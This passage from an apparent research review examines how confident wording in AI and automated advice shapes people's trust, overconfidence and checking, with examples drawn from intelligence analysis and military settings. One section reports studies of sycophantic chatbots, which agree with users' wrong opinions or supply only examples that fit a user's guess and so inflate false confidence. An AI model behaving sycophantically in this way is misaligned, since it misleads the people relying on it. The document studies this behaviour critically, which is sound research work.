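| PaLM 2 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o (small version) | 0.78 | 0.59 |

The readers were only slightly better than chance at telling the models' correct answers from incorrect ones. They also overestimated the models' accuracy, but the choice of questions may explain part of that. The researchers selected questions to cover the whole range of model confidence, which made the set unusually hard, and the models got only 50% to 63% right. Readers who expected the models to do as well as usual would have overestimated them however the answers were worded. The choice of questions is less likely to explain why readers struggled to tell correct and incorrect answers apart, because that ability does not depend on how accurate they think the model is overall.

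In a second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues changed the wording but not the answers. The models began explanations of three lengths with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". Readers' belief rose with each step in stated certainty and with length. GPT-3.5's long explanations typically had 115 words and its short ones 34, while the briefest versions gave only the answer and how sure the model was. Readers' discrimination between right and wrong answers was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the briefest, so the extra text did not help. Steyvers and colleagues had assigned length without regard to whether the answer was right, so length was not evidence of accuracy (its correct ratio was 1), but readers treated it as evidence. A language model can produce a long, orderly draft with almost no work, so length is an especially poor guide to the work behind a machine-written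 assessment.

The researchers then estimated what would happen if the wording matched the model's confidence. They kept only the responses in which the reader happened to see "I am not sure" when the token probability was low, "I am sure" when it was high, and the middle phrase in between. In these responses, readers' estimates were closer to the models' real accuracy and better distinguished correct answers from incorrect ones. This was a simulation, since no reader received matched wording throughout the experiment. A reader who did might learn to rely on it more.

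On the multiple-choice questions, readers also gave their own answers, and matched wording did not make these more accurate. Readers agreed with the model in 82% of all their responses. When they disagreed, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. They could recognise a doubtful answer but did not know enough to choose a better one. An analyst with independent sources might be able to, but readers who rated themselves as knowledgeable about a topic were no better at spotting the model's errors.

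### How machine advice affects people's confidence in themselves

People who take a machine's advice may become more accurate but also more overconfident. In *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) asked people to answer yes-or-no reasoning questions and estimate how likely their answers were to be right. They then showed some participants an answer from GPT-4o, o1 or Llama 3.1, and others the answer with the model's stated confidence. All participants, including a control group that got no help, could then revise their responses.

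Seeing a model's answer raised people's accuracy by 5.6 to 7 percentage points but raised their confidence by more. Overconfidence, initially about 4 points, increased by 4.2 points among people who saw only the answer and by 7.6 points among those who also saw the model's confidence. Adding the model's confidence did not significantly improve accuracy.

Nearly all of the change came from answers that people had been relatively unsure about. For these, seeing the model's answer and confidence raised accuracy by 11.9 points and overconfidence by 14.1 points. Neither changed for answers that people had been surer about. This matters because analysts probably ask for help most often when they are unsure.

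Sun and colleagues classed 80% to 90% as low confidence for a model, and answers in that range made people more overconfident but no more accurate. All the models they tested overestimated their accuracy by at least 20 percentage points on these questions. The best models of 2026 are better calibrated, so the same experiment might now show a smaller rise in overconfidence. Some rise would probably remain, because advice from people can have a similar effect. *The Bad Thing About Good Advice* reports that advice can make overconfidence worse when it agrees with a person's first opinion.

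Greater accuracy combined with greater overconfidence can be harmful, depending on the decision. An official who only has to pick the more probable of two explanations benefits from the accuracy and is not harmed by the overconfidence. But an official may also have to decide how many troops or how much money to commit, and overconfidence leads to committing too much. Sun and colleagues show with a mathematical model that the harm from overcommitting can outweigh the benefit of better answers.

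Machine confidence can even affect judgements that people make before they see the machine's advice. Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *As Confidence Aligns*, asked 270 people to predict from facts such as age, education and occupation whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Each participant answered 40 questions alone, 40 with an AI system and 40 alone again. The system was a conventional statistical model that displayed percentages, not a language model. When working with the system, participants recorded their own answer and confidence before seeing the system's, yet their average confidence moved towards the system's. Part of this shift remained when they worked alone again. The researchers found no significant difference between people who used the system as an adviser and people who only watched it decide.

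A well-calibrated system can still leave its users overconfident. The system in this study got 80% of its answers right, and its average confidence was 80.4%. The participants were right only 64% of the time when working alone, so the system's level of confidence was too high for them. In the middle stage, 201 of the 270 participants were overconfident but still less confident than the system, and the closer their confidence came to the system's, the worse their calibration was.

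Among people who used the system as an adviser, those with poorer calibration had lower final accuracy. They also showed more under-reliance and less over-reliance, probably because people who are too sure of themselves are less willing to accept correct advice. A confident machine might therefore cause over-reliance in some readers, by making its answers more persuasive, and under-reliance in others, by making them too sure of their own answers. These are correlations, however, and no comparison group answered all 120 questions alone, so some of the shift in confidence could have come from practice. Telling people after each question whether they had been right weakened the shift.

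### When a chatbot supplies only examples that fit

A chatbot can strengthen a user's belief without sounding sure of anything if it shows only evidence that fits the belief. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) studies this effect in sycophantic models, which tend to go along with what the user seems to believe. The paper cites earlier work by Wang and colleagues, who found that when users stated a wrong opinion, models from seven families agreed with it 64% of the time on average.

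The Princeton experiment used a classic puzzle in which people try to discover a hidden rule about sets of three numbers. The 557 participants first saw 2-4-6. In each of three rounds, they proposed a rule, rated how likely it was to be right, and received another example from GPT-5.1. The rule was that all three numbers are even, but 2-4-6 also suggests narrower rules, such as even numbers that rise by two. The researchers gave the chatbot different instructions for different groups.

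| How the chatbot chose examples | Participants who found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| No special instructions | 5.9% | +5.4 points |
| To fit the participant's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 points |
| To contradict the participant's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 points |
| From a random list of even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 points |

The chatbot with no special instructions had much the same effect as one told to confirm the user's guess. A fifth group used a chatbot told to be enthusiastic and make people feel clever. In that group, 11.8% found the rule, twice the share in the group whose chatbot had no special instructions, so flattery was not the main problem.

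The updating formula shows why confirming examples mislead. Suppose a participant gives equal odds to the narrow rule (even numbers that rise by two) and the broad one (any even numbers), and one in twenty random sets of even numbers rises by two. The next example is 8-10-12. If the chatbot drew it at random from the sets that fit the true rule, a set rising by two was certain under the narrow rule and had a 5% chance under the broad one. The ratio of these probabilities is 20, so belief in the narrow rule should rise from 50% to about 95%. But a chatbot that picks examples to fit the participant's guess would offer 8-10-12 whichever rule was true. The ratio is then 1, and belief should stay at 50%.

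Batista and Griffiths prove a general version. In their model, many users reason perfectly, except that they mistake the chatbot's examples for random ones. Each user guesses a rule with a probability equal to how likely the evidence so far makes it, and the chatbot then gives that user examples that fit the guess. Each user tends to become surer of their guess, even without any bias in favour of their own ideas. But the average belief in each rule across all users does not change, so the group gets no closer to the truth.

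Confidence rose only slightly in the group that used the ordinary chatbot. Most of the difference from the random group arose because the random group lost confidence when examples contradicted its guesses. The random group also had the most missing final ratings, 16% against 2% in the confirming group, and the puzzle was abstract with little at stake. Still, 94% of the people who used the ordinary chatbot failed to find the rule, and the group became more confident on average. An analyst who tells a model "I think a strike has closed the port" and asks for relevant reporting runs a similar risk. If the model selects five reports that fit, they may look like five pieces of support, even though the model would also have found five for a rival explanation.

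### What happens when errors come to light

Readers trust a confident source less once they see that it was wrong. Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues (2007), in *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility*, had people judge conflicting testimony. In one case, which The Psychologist describes, two witnesses to a car accident disagreed, and people at first believed the confident one. After learning that both witnesses had made a mistake about what they had been doing earlier that day, people found the unconfident witness more credible. The reaction makes sense, because the confident witness had sounded sure even when wrong.

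Sah and colleagues found the same pattern in an experiment that offered prizes for accuracy. Participants guessed people's weights from photographs with the help of a fictional adviser, who was either about 95% or about 30% confident and gave either five right answers or five wrong ones. When participants learned the true weight after each guess, they gave advisers who were confident and wrong the lowest average credibility rating, 2.2, compared with 2.8 for those who were unsure and wrong and 4.0 for those who were confident and right. Accuracy also affected how far participants moved their estimates towards the advice, but the adviser's confidence had no significant effect.

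In a second experiment, with 377 people, one group never learned the true weights. These participants moved 93% of the way towards a confident adviser's answer and 60% of the way towards an unsure one's, whether or not the adviser was right. Yet they rated the confident adviser only slightly more credible, at 3.5 against 3.2. Analysts' stated trust in a machine may therefore understate how much it influences them. When participants had to give up a lottery ticket to learn how accurate the adviser was, confident advisers again had more influence, and participants were less inclined to check them.

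Some people resist treating confidence as a sign of accuracy, even without feedback. *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise* found that people who think reflectively see moderately confident advisers as more expert than highly confident ones. Advisers also seemed more expert when their confidence varied from one prediction to the next. This variation is useful because readers can't use a source's confidence to tell which predictions are more likely to be right if it always sounds equally sure. Analysts are supposed to question their sources, which might partly protect them from mistaking confidence for accuracy.

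Readers of intelligence are mostly in the position of the group that never learned the true weights. An outcome may take years to become clear or may stay secret, and a warning that prompts an official to act can prevent the event it predicted. Learning how far to trust a machine's confident wording takes longer than learning how accurate the machine is, because only its errors show how often it sounds sure when it is wrong. If a model is right 90% of the time and a reader eventually learns how ten of its claims turned out, there is a 35% chance that all ten were right and the reader learned nothing about how the model sounds when it is wrong. On average the reader sees one error, which is too few to estimate a rate. If the agency then replaces the model with a newer one, the reader has to start learning this again for the new model.

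In *The Role of Decision Confidence in Advice-Taking and Trust Formation*, Pescetelli and Yeung propose that people who cannot check whether advice was correct judge an adviser by how often it agrees with opinions they already hold with confidence. This can work well when those opinions are usually right and the adviser forms its views independently. But a chatbot that adjusts its answers to the user's views would seem trustworthy by this measure even if it were unreliable.

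## Why a confident answer leads people to check less

A reader may know that a machine gets one claim in twenty wrong and still miss the errors. Finding them requires checking, for example by opening the report that a draft cites or looking for one that contradicts the draft. People tend to check less when a machine supplies an answer, even if they think poorly of the machine.

### Missed events in simulated cockpits

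Psychologists first studied this problem in aviation, where computers had taken over much of the navigation and fault detection. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had pilots of computerised aircraft fly simulated flights on which the automation could lead them into error. They divided the errors that automation bias causes into two kinds. An error of omission occurs when a person misses a problem because the machine did not alert them to it. An analyst would make this error by overlooking a troop movement that a model's summary left out. An error of commission occurs when a person follows a wrong instruction without checking it, or despite evidence against it. An analyst would make this error by repeating a statement from the summary that a port is open when a satellite image in the same file shows it closed.

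Skitka's *Automation*, a report to NASA, describes an experiment that measured both errors. Eighty students used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while they watched four gauges and a map for events that required them to press a button. Half had an automated aid that announced the events and told them what to do. They knew that the aid could fail and that the gauges and map were always right. Across 100 events, the aid failed to announce an event six times and gave a wrong instruction six times.

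On average, students with the aid missed 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while students without it missed 0.18. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, although the correct information was on the same screen. The table shows the average number of events each group handled correctly.

| Events | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| 88 on which the aid was right | 83.0 | 71.9 |
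| 12 on which the aid failed | 5.6 | 11.8 |
| All 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

With the aid, the students made about 11 fewer routine mistakes but about 6 more mistakes on the 12 events where it failed. Their overall performance improved, but they would have been better off without the aid if a mistake on one of those 12 events did more than about 1.8 times the harm of a routine mistake.

The aid announced 94% of events, but the students who used it estimated that it announced about 81% on average. They left the gauges unwatched even though they thought the aid was less reliable than it was, so excessive trust does not explain these results.

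In a second experiment, with 144 students, Skitka tried several remedies. Adding a second crew member had no effect on either kind of error. Neither did telling people that they must verify the aid's instructions, or displaying the word "Verify" beside each one, which suggests that the standard notices that chatbots can make mistakes may not help much either. Teaching people about the two kinds of error reduced commission errors from 3.84 out of six under the ordinary training to 2.59, but it did not reduce omissions. A wrong instruction gives people something to check, but when the aid gives no instruction, they have to remember to look without a prompt. An analyst faces the same difficulty with whatever a machine-written summary leaves out.

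### Divided attention and rare errors

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviews research on automation bias and on complacency, which means poor monitoring of a machine that seems to be working, and explains both through attention. Complacency appears when people have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for their attention. In Skitka's experiment, the joystick needed constant attention, while the machine seemed to be taking care of the gauges.

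One of Skitka's results fits this account less well. Students with the aid did not track the target significantly better than the others, and they reported the same effort, so it is unclear what they did with the attention they withdrew from the gauges. It is still plausible, as the account predicts, that an intelligence analyst with one draft to review will catch more of a model's errors than one with five drafts and a deadline.

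Greater accuracy can lead people to check even less, because almost every check seems like wasted effort. A person who checks every answer from a machine that is right 94% of the time finds about 16 correct answers for each wrong one. If the machine is right 99% of the time, they find 99.

Suppose a model gets 10 of every 100 claims wrong and an analyst checks 80 of the 100 at random. If a check always exposes an error, two false claims get through on average. The agency then buys a better model that gets only 4 wrong, and the analyst, impressed, checks only 25. Now an average of three get through, so the finished report is less accurate even though the model is better. The remaining errors are also likely to be harder to spot, because a better model makes fewer obvious mistakes, such as an impossible date, that would prompt a reader to look more closely.

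### An experiment with fact-checkers

Skitka's aid gave instructions but no confidence level. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025, revised August 2026) measured how people's effort changes with a machine's stated confidence. In the first stage, 1,501 people in the United States each judged whether 30 statements based on Wikipedia were true. Beside each statement they saw GPT-4o's probability that it was true, a link to a Google search, and a slider for entering their own probability. A figure near 0% or 100% meant the AI was confident, and one near 50% meant it was uncertain.

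The participants knew far more about the model they were using than most analysts know about theirs. The researchers had calibrated GPT-4o's figures against statements with known answers, explained this to the participants and tested whether they had understood it. Participants also learned the right answer after every statement. They earned 35 cents for each correct answer, and greater accuracy improved their chance of winning a further $20.

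Participants spent about 40% less time on statements that the AI rated 100% likely to be true than on those it rated 50%, and they consulted outside sources less often. Checking less would have done no harm if they had accepted the AI's answer, but they often overruled it. When the AI's figure was below 33% or above 69%, they were less accurate than they would have been by copying it. When the figure was 50%, they got 62% right, compared with the 50% the AI would have got alone. These gains and losses roughly cancelled out, and participants got 73.5% of all statements right, compared with 73.3% for the AI alone.

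People may give a machine too little weight because they underrate it or because they overrate themselves. To find out which, Agarwal and colleagues used a second stage in which participants judged some statements without seeing the AI's figure, which showed how good their own research was. A simplified version of their analysis treats a person's final belief as a combination of two sets of odds:

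Final odds = (AI's odds)^*b* × (odds suggested by the person's own research)^*c*

If true and false statements are equally common, and the AI and the person make their mistakes independently, both weights should be 1. The estimates were 0.8 for *b* and 1.6 for *c*. Suppose the AI gives a statement an 80% chance of being true (odds of 4) and a quick search suggests 30% (odds of 3/7). The correct combined odds are 4 × 3/7, or about 1.7, which is a 63% chance that the statement is true. With the estimated weights, the combined odds are about 0.78, or a 44% chance, so the person wrongly overrules the AI.

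The participants' main fault was too much faith in their own research. Of the statements they called certainly false, 29% were true. The researchers calculated that removing this overconfidence would have raised accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, while correcting participants' view of the AI would have added only 0.1. An earlier study of radiologists found the opposite. The radiologists gave a weight of 0.26 to the AI and 0.87 to their own reading, so they judged themselves fairly well but largely disregarded the AI. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that professionals may know their own abilities but distrust outside advice. If that is right, intelligence analysts might resemble the radiologists more than the fact-checkers.

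Seeing the AI's figure reduced the effort people put into their own research but lowered its accuracy by only about 0.1 points overall, and by 2.7 points on statements that the AI put below 25%. In this experiment, people lost more accuracy by rejecting good advice than by failing to check bad advice.

### Leaving the confident cases to the machine

Based on these results, Agarwal and colleagues recommend letting the AI decide the cases on which it is confident and sending people only the uncertain ones. People improve the outcome only where they are right more often than the AI, which in this task meant cases where the AI's figure was between 33% and 69%. Outside that range, people overruled more correct answers than wrong ones. The second stage of the experiment tested this approach.

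| Who decided | Statements judged correctly |
|---|---|
| People, without the AI's figure | 68.9% |
| People, with the AI's figure | 72.3% |
| AI alone | 73.3% |
| AI on confident cases, people on the rest without its figure | 74.7% |
| AI on confident cases, people on the rest with its figure | 74.9% |

The last two results do not differ significantly, so almost all of the gain came from dividing the work between people and the AI rather than from having both work on the same statement.

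People have less to add when the model is better. GPT-5.6 Sol with web access got 86.4% of a sample of the statements right. Agarwal and colleagues predict that people would get 83.0% right if they saw Sol's figures and made every decision themselves. They predict that the best division of work, with people handling 14% of the statements, would reach 86.7%. Both predictions assume that people would respond to Sol's figures as they did to GPT-4o's.

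An intelligence agency that wanted to copy this design would need to find its own cut-off points. It would have to measure how often the machine is right at each level of confidence and how often analysts are right when they see that level. Both measurements require cases with known answers. To confirm that claims given a 90% probability are true between 85% and 95% of the time, an agency would need about 140 resolved claims at that level. The Canadian forecasts that Mandel and Barnes scored took about six years to accumulate, and an agency would probably replace a language model several times in that period. Even facts from an encyclopedia can be hard to settle. When Agarwal and colleagues inspected 20 of Sol's apparent errors, they found that the database's answer was wrong or ambiguous in 12 of them.

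The design also counts every mistake as equally bad, which suits trivia better than warnings of attack. Wikipedia is not written to deceive its readers, whereas an adversary may try to deceive an agency. An adversary who learned which kinds of claim the agency accepts without human review could plant false claims of those kinds.

### Following wrong answers

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, studied what happens when a confident machine is wrong half the time. They used seven puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

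In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult GPT-4o in a chat window. For each puzzle, hidden instructions made the chatbot give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, at random, with a short, confident explanation. Those with access opened the chat on slightly more than half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed 93% of the right answers and 80% of the wrong ones.

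The third experiment, with 450 people, tested a remedy. Some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and learned immediately whether each answer was right. The table gives the percentage of puzzles people solved. The columns for a chatbot include puzzles on which people chose not to consult it.

| Experiment | No chatbot | Chatbot gives right answers | Chatbot gives wrong answers |
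|---|---|---|---|
| First | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
| Third, no rewards or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
| Third, rewards and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

With rewards and feedback, people who opened the chat rejected 42% of its wrong answers, up from 20%, and accepted slightly more of its right ones. But they still followed most of the wrong answers, and with a faulty chatbot they scored well below the 64.2% they managed without one. Shaw and Nave tested rewards and feedback only together, so it is unclear which caused the improvement. Rewards would be easier to give analysts than feedback.

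A second experiment gave some participants only 30 seconds per puzzle. Without the chatbot, the time limit cut accuracy from 47% to 33%. Both the timed and untimed groups were poor at telling the chatbot's right answers from its wrong ones, and the time limit did not reliably change this.

Access to the chatbot also raised confidence. In the first experiment, people with the chatbot were 77% confident in their answers on average, compared with 65% for people without it, but their accuracy was only about five points higher. Their confidence did not fall significantly when they received more wrong answers from the chatbot. In the third experiment, where people rated each answer separately, they were about as confident when the chatbot was wrong as when it was right.

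Shaw and Nave call this behaviour cognitive surrender, meaning that people adopt a machine's answer with little scrutiny instead of forming their own. They present it as evidence for a third, artificial system of thought outside the brain, alongside the fast intuition and slow deliberation of earlier theories. But the experiments recorded people's answers and not their thoughts, and the observable behaviour is much the same as in Skitka's commission errors.

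The 80% figure also overstates the chatbot's influence. It covers only people who chose to ask the chatbot, and they may have been the ones who were stuck. Many would have reached the same wrong answer alone, since people working without the chatbot failed more than half of the puzzles. The fall in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% is a better measure of the harm. People who had used ChatGPT before had good reason to expect it to solve short puzzles, and only the group with feedback could discover that this version was unreliable. Shaw and Nave accept that deferring to a better system can be the best choice. Because the chatbot always sounded confident, the experiments cannot show whether a hesitant one would have prompted more checking.

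### Why people who check less may not notice

The rise in confidence may itself result from doing less work. Someone who reads a fluent solution doesn't see the signs of difficulty, such as a false start or two conflicting conclusions, that they would see if they struggled through the problem themselves.

Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance* describes a study consistent with this explanation. About 500 people, half of them using ChatGPT, answered reasoning questions from the US law school admission test and estimated how well they had done, with extra pay for accurate estimates. Those who used ChatGPT got better results but overestimated them. Most rarely sent more than one prompt per question, and they often copied the question into the chat and accepted the answer. Robin Welsch, one of the researchers, takes this as a sign of blind trust, although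 someone who sent only one prompt may still have read the answer critically. The researchers suggest that such brief exchanges gave people too few cues for judging their own performance.

In most research on how people judge their own performance, the weakest performers overestimate themselves most. That pattern disappeared among ChatGPT users, and those who knew more about AI were more overconfident. General training in how AI works may therefore do little to make analysts check more. Skitka's training, which had some success, instead covered the specific mistakes people make when they use a machine.

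### When skipping a check makes sense

Checking takes time that an analyst could spend on something else, so checking everything would also be a mistake. A check is worth making if:

Chance that the claim is wrong × share of errors the check finds × cost of a missed error > cost of the check

Suppose a check takes 20 minutes and finds 80% of errors. The table shows how many hours of work an error must waste before the check is worthwhile.

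| Chance that the claim is wrong | Check if a missed error would cost more than |
|---|---|
| 30% | 1.4 hours |
| 5% | 8.3 hours |
| 1% | 42 hours |

If a wrong date in a background paragraph would take two hours to correct later, the analyst should check it when the machine has a 30% chance of being wrong and leave it when the chance is 5%. In such cases it is sensible to check confident claims less, which is roughly what the fact-checkers did. But if an error about a ship's cargo would set off 200 hours of military planning, the claim is worth checking even at a 1% chance of error. People go wrong when they decide whether to check based only on the machine's confidence and ignore the consequences of an error.

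People also go wrong when a model's confidence is unjustified. Suppose a model gives 95% confidence to a set of claims of which 30% are wrong, and each error would waste four hours. An analyst who believes the figure will skip a 20-minute check that seems to save only about 10 minutes on average. The check would actually save 58 minutes, so skipping it wastes 38 minutes on average. Skitka's students had less reason to skip checks, since they knew that the aid could fail and could check it by glancing at a gauge.

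Even when the figures are right, the analyst who saves the 20 minutes and meets a deadline is often not the one who bears the consequences of an error. Those fall on an official or a military unit, so a choice that is reasonable for the analyst can be bad for the government. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, singles out national security and military operations as settings where automation bias is a significant challenge because the stakes are high.

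The formula also leaves out two benefits of checking. First, it keeps analysts in practice. Shaw and Nave cite research on endoscopy in which doctors who repeatedly deferred to an AI system became worse at making diagnoses without it. Second, it shows analysts how reliable the machine is. An analyst who checks only the claims that sound doubtful will never learn how often the confident ones are wrong, so cannot tell whether the 5% in the table should be 30%. Checking a small random sample of confident claims would let the analyst estimate that error rate, which is one argument for rules that require some checks however confident the machine sounds.

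## What experiments with military and intelligence participants found

Most of the people in the experiments described so far were students or paid volunteers. Soldiers and intelligence analysts might respond differently to confident machine assessments, because they are trained to weigh evidence and their mistakes can get people killed. In one experiment, American officer cadets followed wrong machine advice less than half as often as civilians of a similar age. In another, soldiers studying intelligence answered questions better with an AI tool but did not become more confident. Neither experiment tested whether confident wording sways analysts.

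Ideally, the tasks in these studies would resemble all-source analysis, in which an analyst combines satellite images, intercepted messages, agents' reports and public information into one judgement. The sources may conflict, and the work can take days.

### The West Point experiment

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) tested 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point, which trains army officers. They ran the experiment in May 2025 with volunteers from a compulsory course, and 45% of those invited completed it. They compared the cadets with the 702 respondents to a 2022 survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. That survey covered about 9,000 adults in nine countries (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*).

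Participants looked at pictures of aircraft and used the taper of the wings and the shapes of the wing tips and tail to decide whether each was friendly or hostile. They practised on five pictures with feedback and no time limit, then had seven or ten seconds to identify each of ten more. In most rounds, an adviser then recommended an answer, and participants could keep or change their own.

The survey software chose at random whether the adviser was an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and whether the recommendation was right. It also chose whether to describe the adviser as having "undergone extensive testing and training" for the task or as still in testing and training. The table shows how often participants changed their answers.

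| Adviser | Cadets | Young civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Extensively tested | 8.5% | 11.7% |
| Still in testing | 4.6% | 11.4% |
| AI algorithm | 6.5% | 12.1% |
| Human analyst | 6.1% | 11.1% |

Cadets changed their answers almost twice as often for an extensively tested adviser as for one still in testing, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. Whether the adviser was a machine made little difference to them. Neither the adviser's level of testing nor whether it was a machine had a significant effect on the young civilians. Summary tables in the same paper give higher overall rates, 14% for cadets and 23% for civilians, without explanation. In both sets of figures, cadets changed their answers a little more than half as often as civilians.

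Kahn and colleagues conclude that the cadets' trust was better calibrated, because it depended more on evidence of reliability than on the type of adviser. They tested this by looking at how often people followed wrong advice.

### Following wrong advice and rejecting right advice

The researchers limited this analysis to AI advice in the five easier rounds, where participants could check a recommendation against the picture. The fourth row of the table is calculated from their counts.

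| | Cadets | Young civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Easier rounds with AI advice | 516 | 1,592 |
| Changed to a wrong answer on the AI's advice | 20 | 143 |
| Share of all these rounds | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Share of the rounds with wrong advice (about half) | about 8% | about 18% |
| Regression estimate | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The rates of 3.9% and 9.0% include rounds in which the AI was right and could not have misled anyone. The regression, a statistical model, used only rounds with wrong advice, which roughly halves the number of rounds and so roughly doubles the rates. It also adjusted for differences between the groups in practice scores, background in AI, trust in AI, age and sex, but the close match between the last two rows suggests that these adjustments changed little.

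The regression estimates are more useful to an agency because they measure how often a wrong recommendation misled people. The cadets' estimate is imprecise because it is based on only about 20 errors. Its 95% confidence interval is 4.4% to 12.1%, compared with 15.0% to 21.3% for civilians.

The figures for rejecting correct advice are much less informative. Kahn and colleagues report that cadets rejected it in 44.4% of rounds and civilians in 45.1%, and conclude that both groups were more likely to reject correct advice than to accept incorrect advice. But they counted advice as followed only if the participant changed their answer. Someone who identified an aircraft correctly, saw that the AI agreed and kept their answer therefore seems to have been counted as rejecting the AI's advice.

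The numbers are hard to explain any other way. The AI was right in about 258 of the cadets' 516 rounds. During practice, cadets had identified 77% of aircraft correctly. If they did as well in the easier rounds, correct advice would have contradicted their first answer only about 60 times, yet the paper reports 229 rejections.

This measure barely distinguishes good use of advice from bad. A cadet whose first answers were right 77% of the time would score about 39% by accepting all correct advice and 50% by accepting none. Civilians' first answers were probably less accurate, which would give them a different range, so the similar scores do not show that the two groups were equally willing to accept correct advice. The experiment does not show how much participants under-relied on advice, because that would require counting only the rounds in which correct advice contradicted a wrong first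 answer.

### Whether the cadets showed better judgement

The software made tested and untested advisers right equally often, so the cadets could not become more accurate by considering an adviser's testing record. Preferring a tested system is usually sensible, and they had no reason to think this case was different. But because reliability never varied, the experiment cannot show that people's trust matches reliability.

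The design also rewarded people for ignoring advice. All the advisers were right about half the time, so a cadet who was right 77% of the time alone would have fallen to about 50% by following every recommendation. Participants could have avoided errors of commission either by assessing every recommendation wisely or by stubbornly refusing to change any answer. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that a participant who keeps an answer may be confident in it rather than distrustful of the AI.

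Many of the civilians had good reason to be less confident. They identified only 52% of the practice aircraft correctly, barely better than guessing, and they learned this from the feedback. It is reasonable for someone who is guessing to defer to an adviser with some training. Cadets still made fewer errors after the regression adjusted for practice scores, but a score based on five pictures is a rough measure of skill, so the adjustment probably removed only part of the effect of skill.

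The groups differed in other ways too. The cadets were at West Point, an American military academy, while the civilians came from nine countries. Of the cadets, 72% were men and 59% were studying science or engineering, compared with 43% and 36% of the civilians. The cadets also took part three years later, when AI tools were more familiar. Kahn and colleagues argue that the three-year gap matters little because recognising aircraft does not depend on knowledge of technology. They also say they cannot prove that West Point's training caused the difference in results.

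The cadets' attitudes are consistent with a cautious approach. They were more likely than the civilians to agree that AI has many beneficial uses. But when asked whether AI is, on balance, more accurate than people, cadets who disagreed outnumbered those who agreed by about 7 percentage points, while civilians who agreed outnumbered those who disagreed by about 27 points. Cadets also scored higher on an index of knowledge of, familiarity with and experience of AI. Yet neither that index nor general trust in AI significantly predicted who would follow wrong advice, so the experiment gives little evidence that knowing more about AI protected the cadets.

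The confidence cue in this experiment was one sentence about the adviser's testing record. It was more like a notice that a system scored 94% in testing than an assertive paragraph, which can make a particular claim sound certain. The task also differed greatly from all-source analysis. Participants compared one picture with a guide for a few seconds and chose between two answers, while an analyst may have no guide to check a claim against. The design did not measure errors of omission, because participants always gave their own answer before receiving advice.

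### The nine-country experiment

The larger survey by Horowitz and Kahn used the same task and descriptions. Its participants were representative of adults in seven countries, including the United States, Britain and Japan, and of urban adults in China and Russia. They changed their answers in 23% of the rounds in which they received advice.

The sample was large enough for the researchers to detect a small effect of the adviser's testing record. People were a little under 2 percentage points more likely to change their answer if the adviser had been extensively tested. When both advisers had been extensively tested, people followed the human more often than the AI. They preferred the AI when both were still in testing, so they do not seem to be averse to algorithms in general. Horowitz and Kahn suggest that people may think even a half-finished algorithm makes fewer mistakes than a half-trained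 person.

The effect of the testing record depended on how well people had done in practice. Those who had identified every practice aircraft correctly changed their answer about 20% of the time when the AI was described as tested and 16% when it was described as still in testing. Those with low scores responded to AI advice at about the same rate under both descriptions. The West Point cadets had high practice scores, so they may have paid attention to the testing record because they were good at the task, as skilled civilians did, rather than because of their military education.

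The testing record's influence also depended on people's general trust in AI. It made a substantial difference among those with above-average trust and had less influence on those with below-average trust. Displaying test results beside a model's answers might therefore have the most effect on analysts who already trust AI, and the least on those whose under-reliance an agency hopes to correct.

In the study's best-known finding, people with the least background in AI had an estimated 20% chance of changing their answer on an AI's advice. The chance rose to 25% for people with a moderate background and fell to 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a version of the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge overestimate how much they understand. In their view, beginners reject AI, people with some knowledge rely on it too much, and the best informed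 use it appropriately.

The curve shows how often people changed their answers, whether the change corrected a mistake or introduced one. A fall from 25% to 16% could mean that well-informed people were more discerning or that they took less notice of advice, right or wrong. There is better evidence of discernment among people who had done poorly in practice. When they switched between right and wrong answers, the proportion of switches that were corrections rose from about 50% among those with the least background in AI to nearly 70% among those with the most. However, few participants had an extensive background, and people who know about AI may differ in other ways that help them recognise good advice.

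### Soldiers answering an intelligence question

In *The use of artificial intelligence in military intelligence*, Nitzl, Cyran and colleagues (2025) set a task much closer to an analyst's work. They recruited 30 soldiers from a German master's programme in intelligence and security studies and analysed the results of 29. Each had half an hour to brief a commander on the sarin attack that killed at least 86 people in the Syrian town of Khan Shaykhun on 4 April 2017. Western governments said Syrian aircraft had dropped the gas, while Syria, Russia and Iran said conventional bombs had hit a store of gas belonging to insurgents.

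The evidence was 50 media articles, some from outlets publishing in French, Russian, Arabic or Persian. About a third were directly useful, a third mentioned the attack only in passing, and the rest were irrelevant but contained the words "Syria" and "poison gas". Fourteen participants used deepCOM, a language-model tool that answered questions with references, summarised articles and highlighted names, places and dates. The other 15 used an ordinary keyword search.

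Participants first spent 25 minutes answering questions and citing sources. They then had five minutes to judge how likely various statements were on NATO's five-point scale, and to rate their confidence as low, medium or high based on the quality of the information. This rating is close to the analytic confidence that agencies attach to their judgements. Seven experienced military analysts did the same task without the AI functions or a time limit, and took almost four hours on average. Their answers served as the standard.

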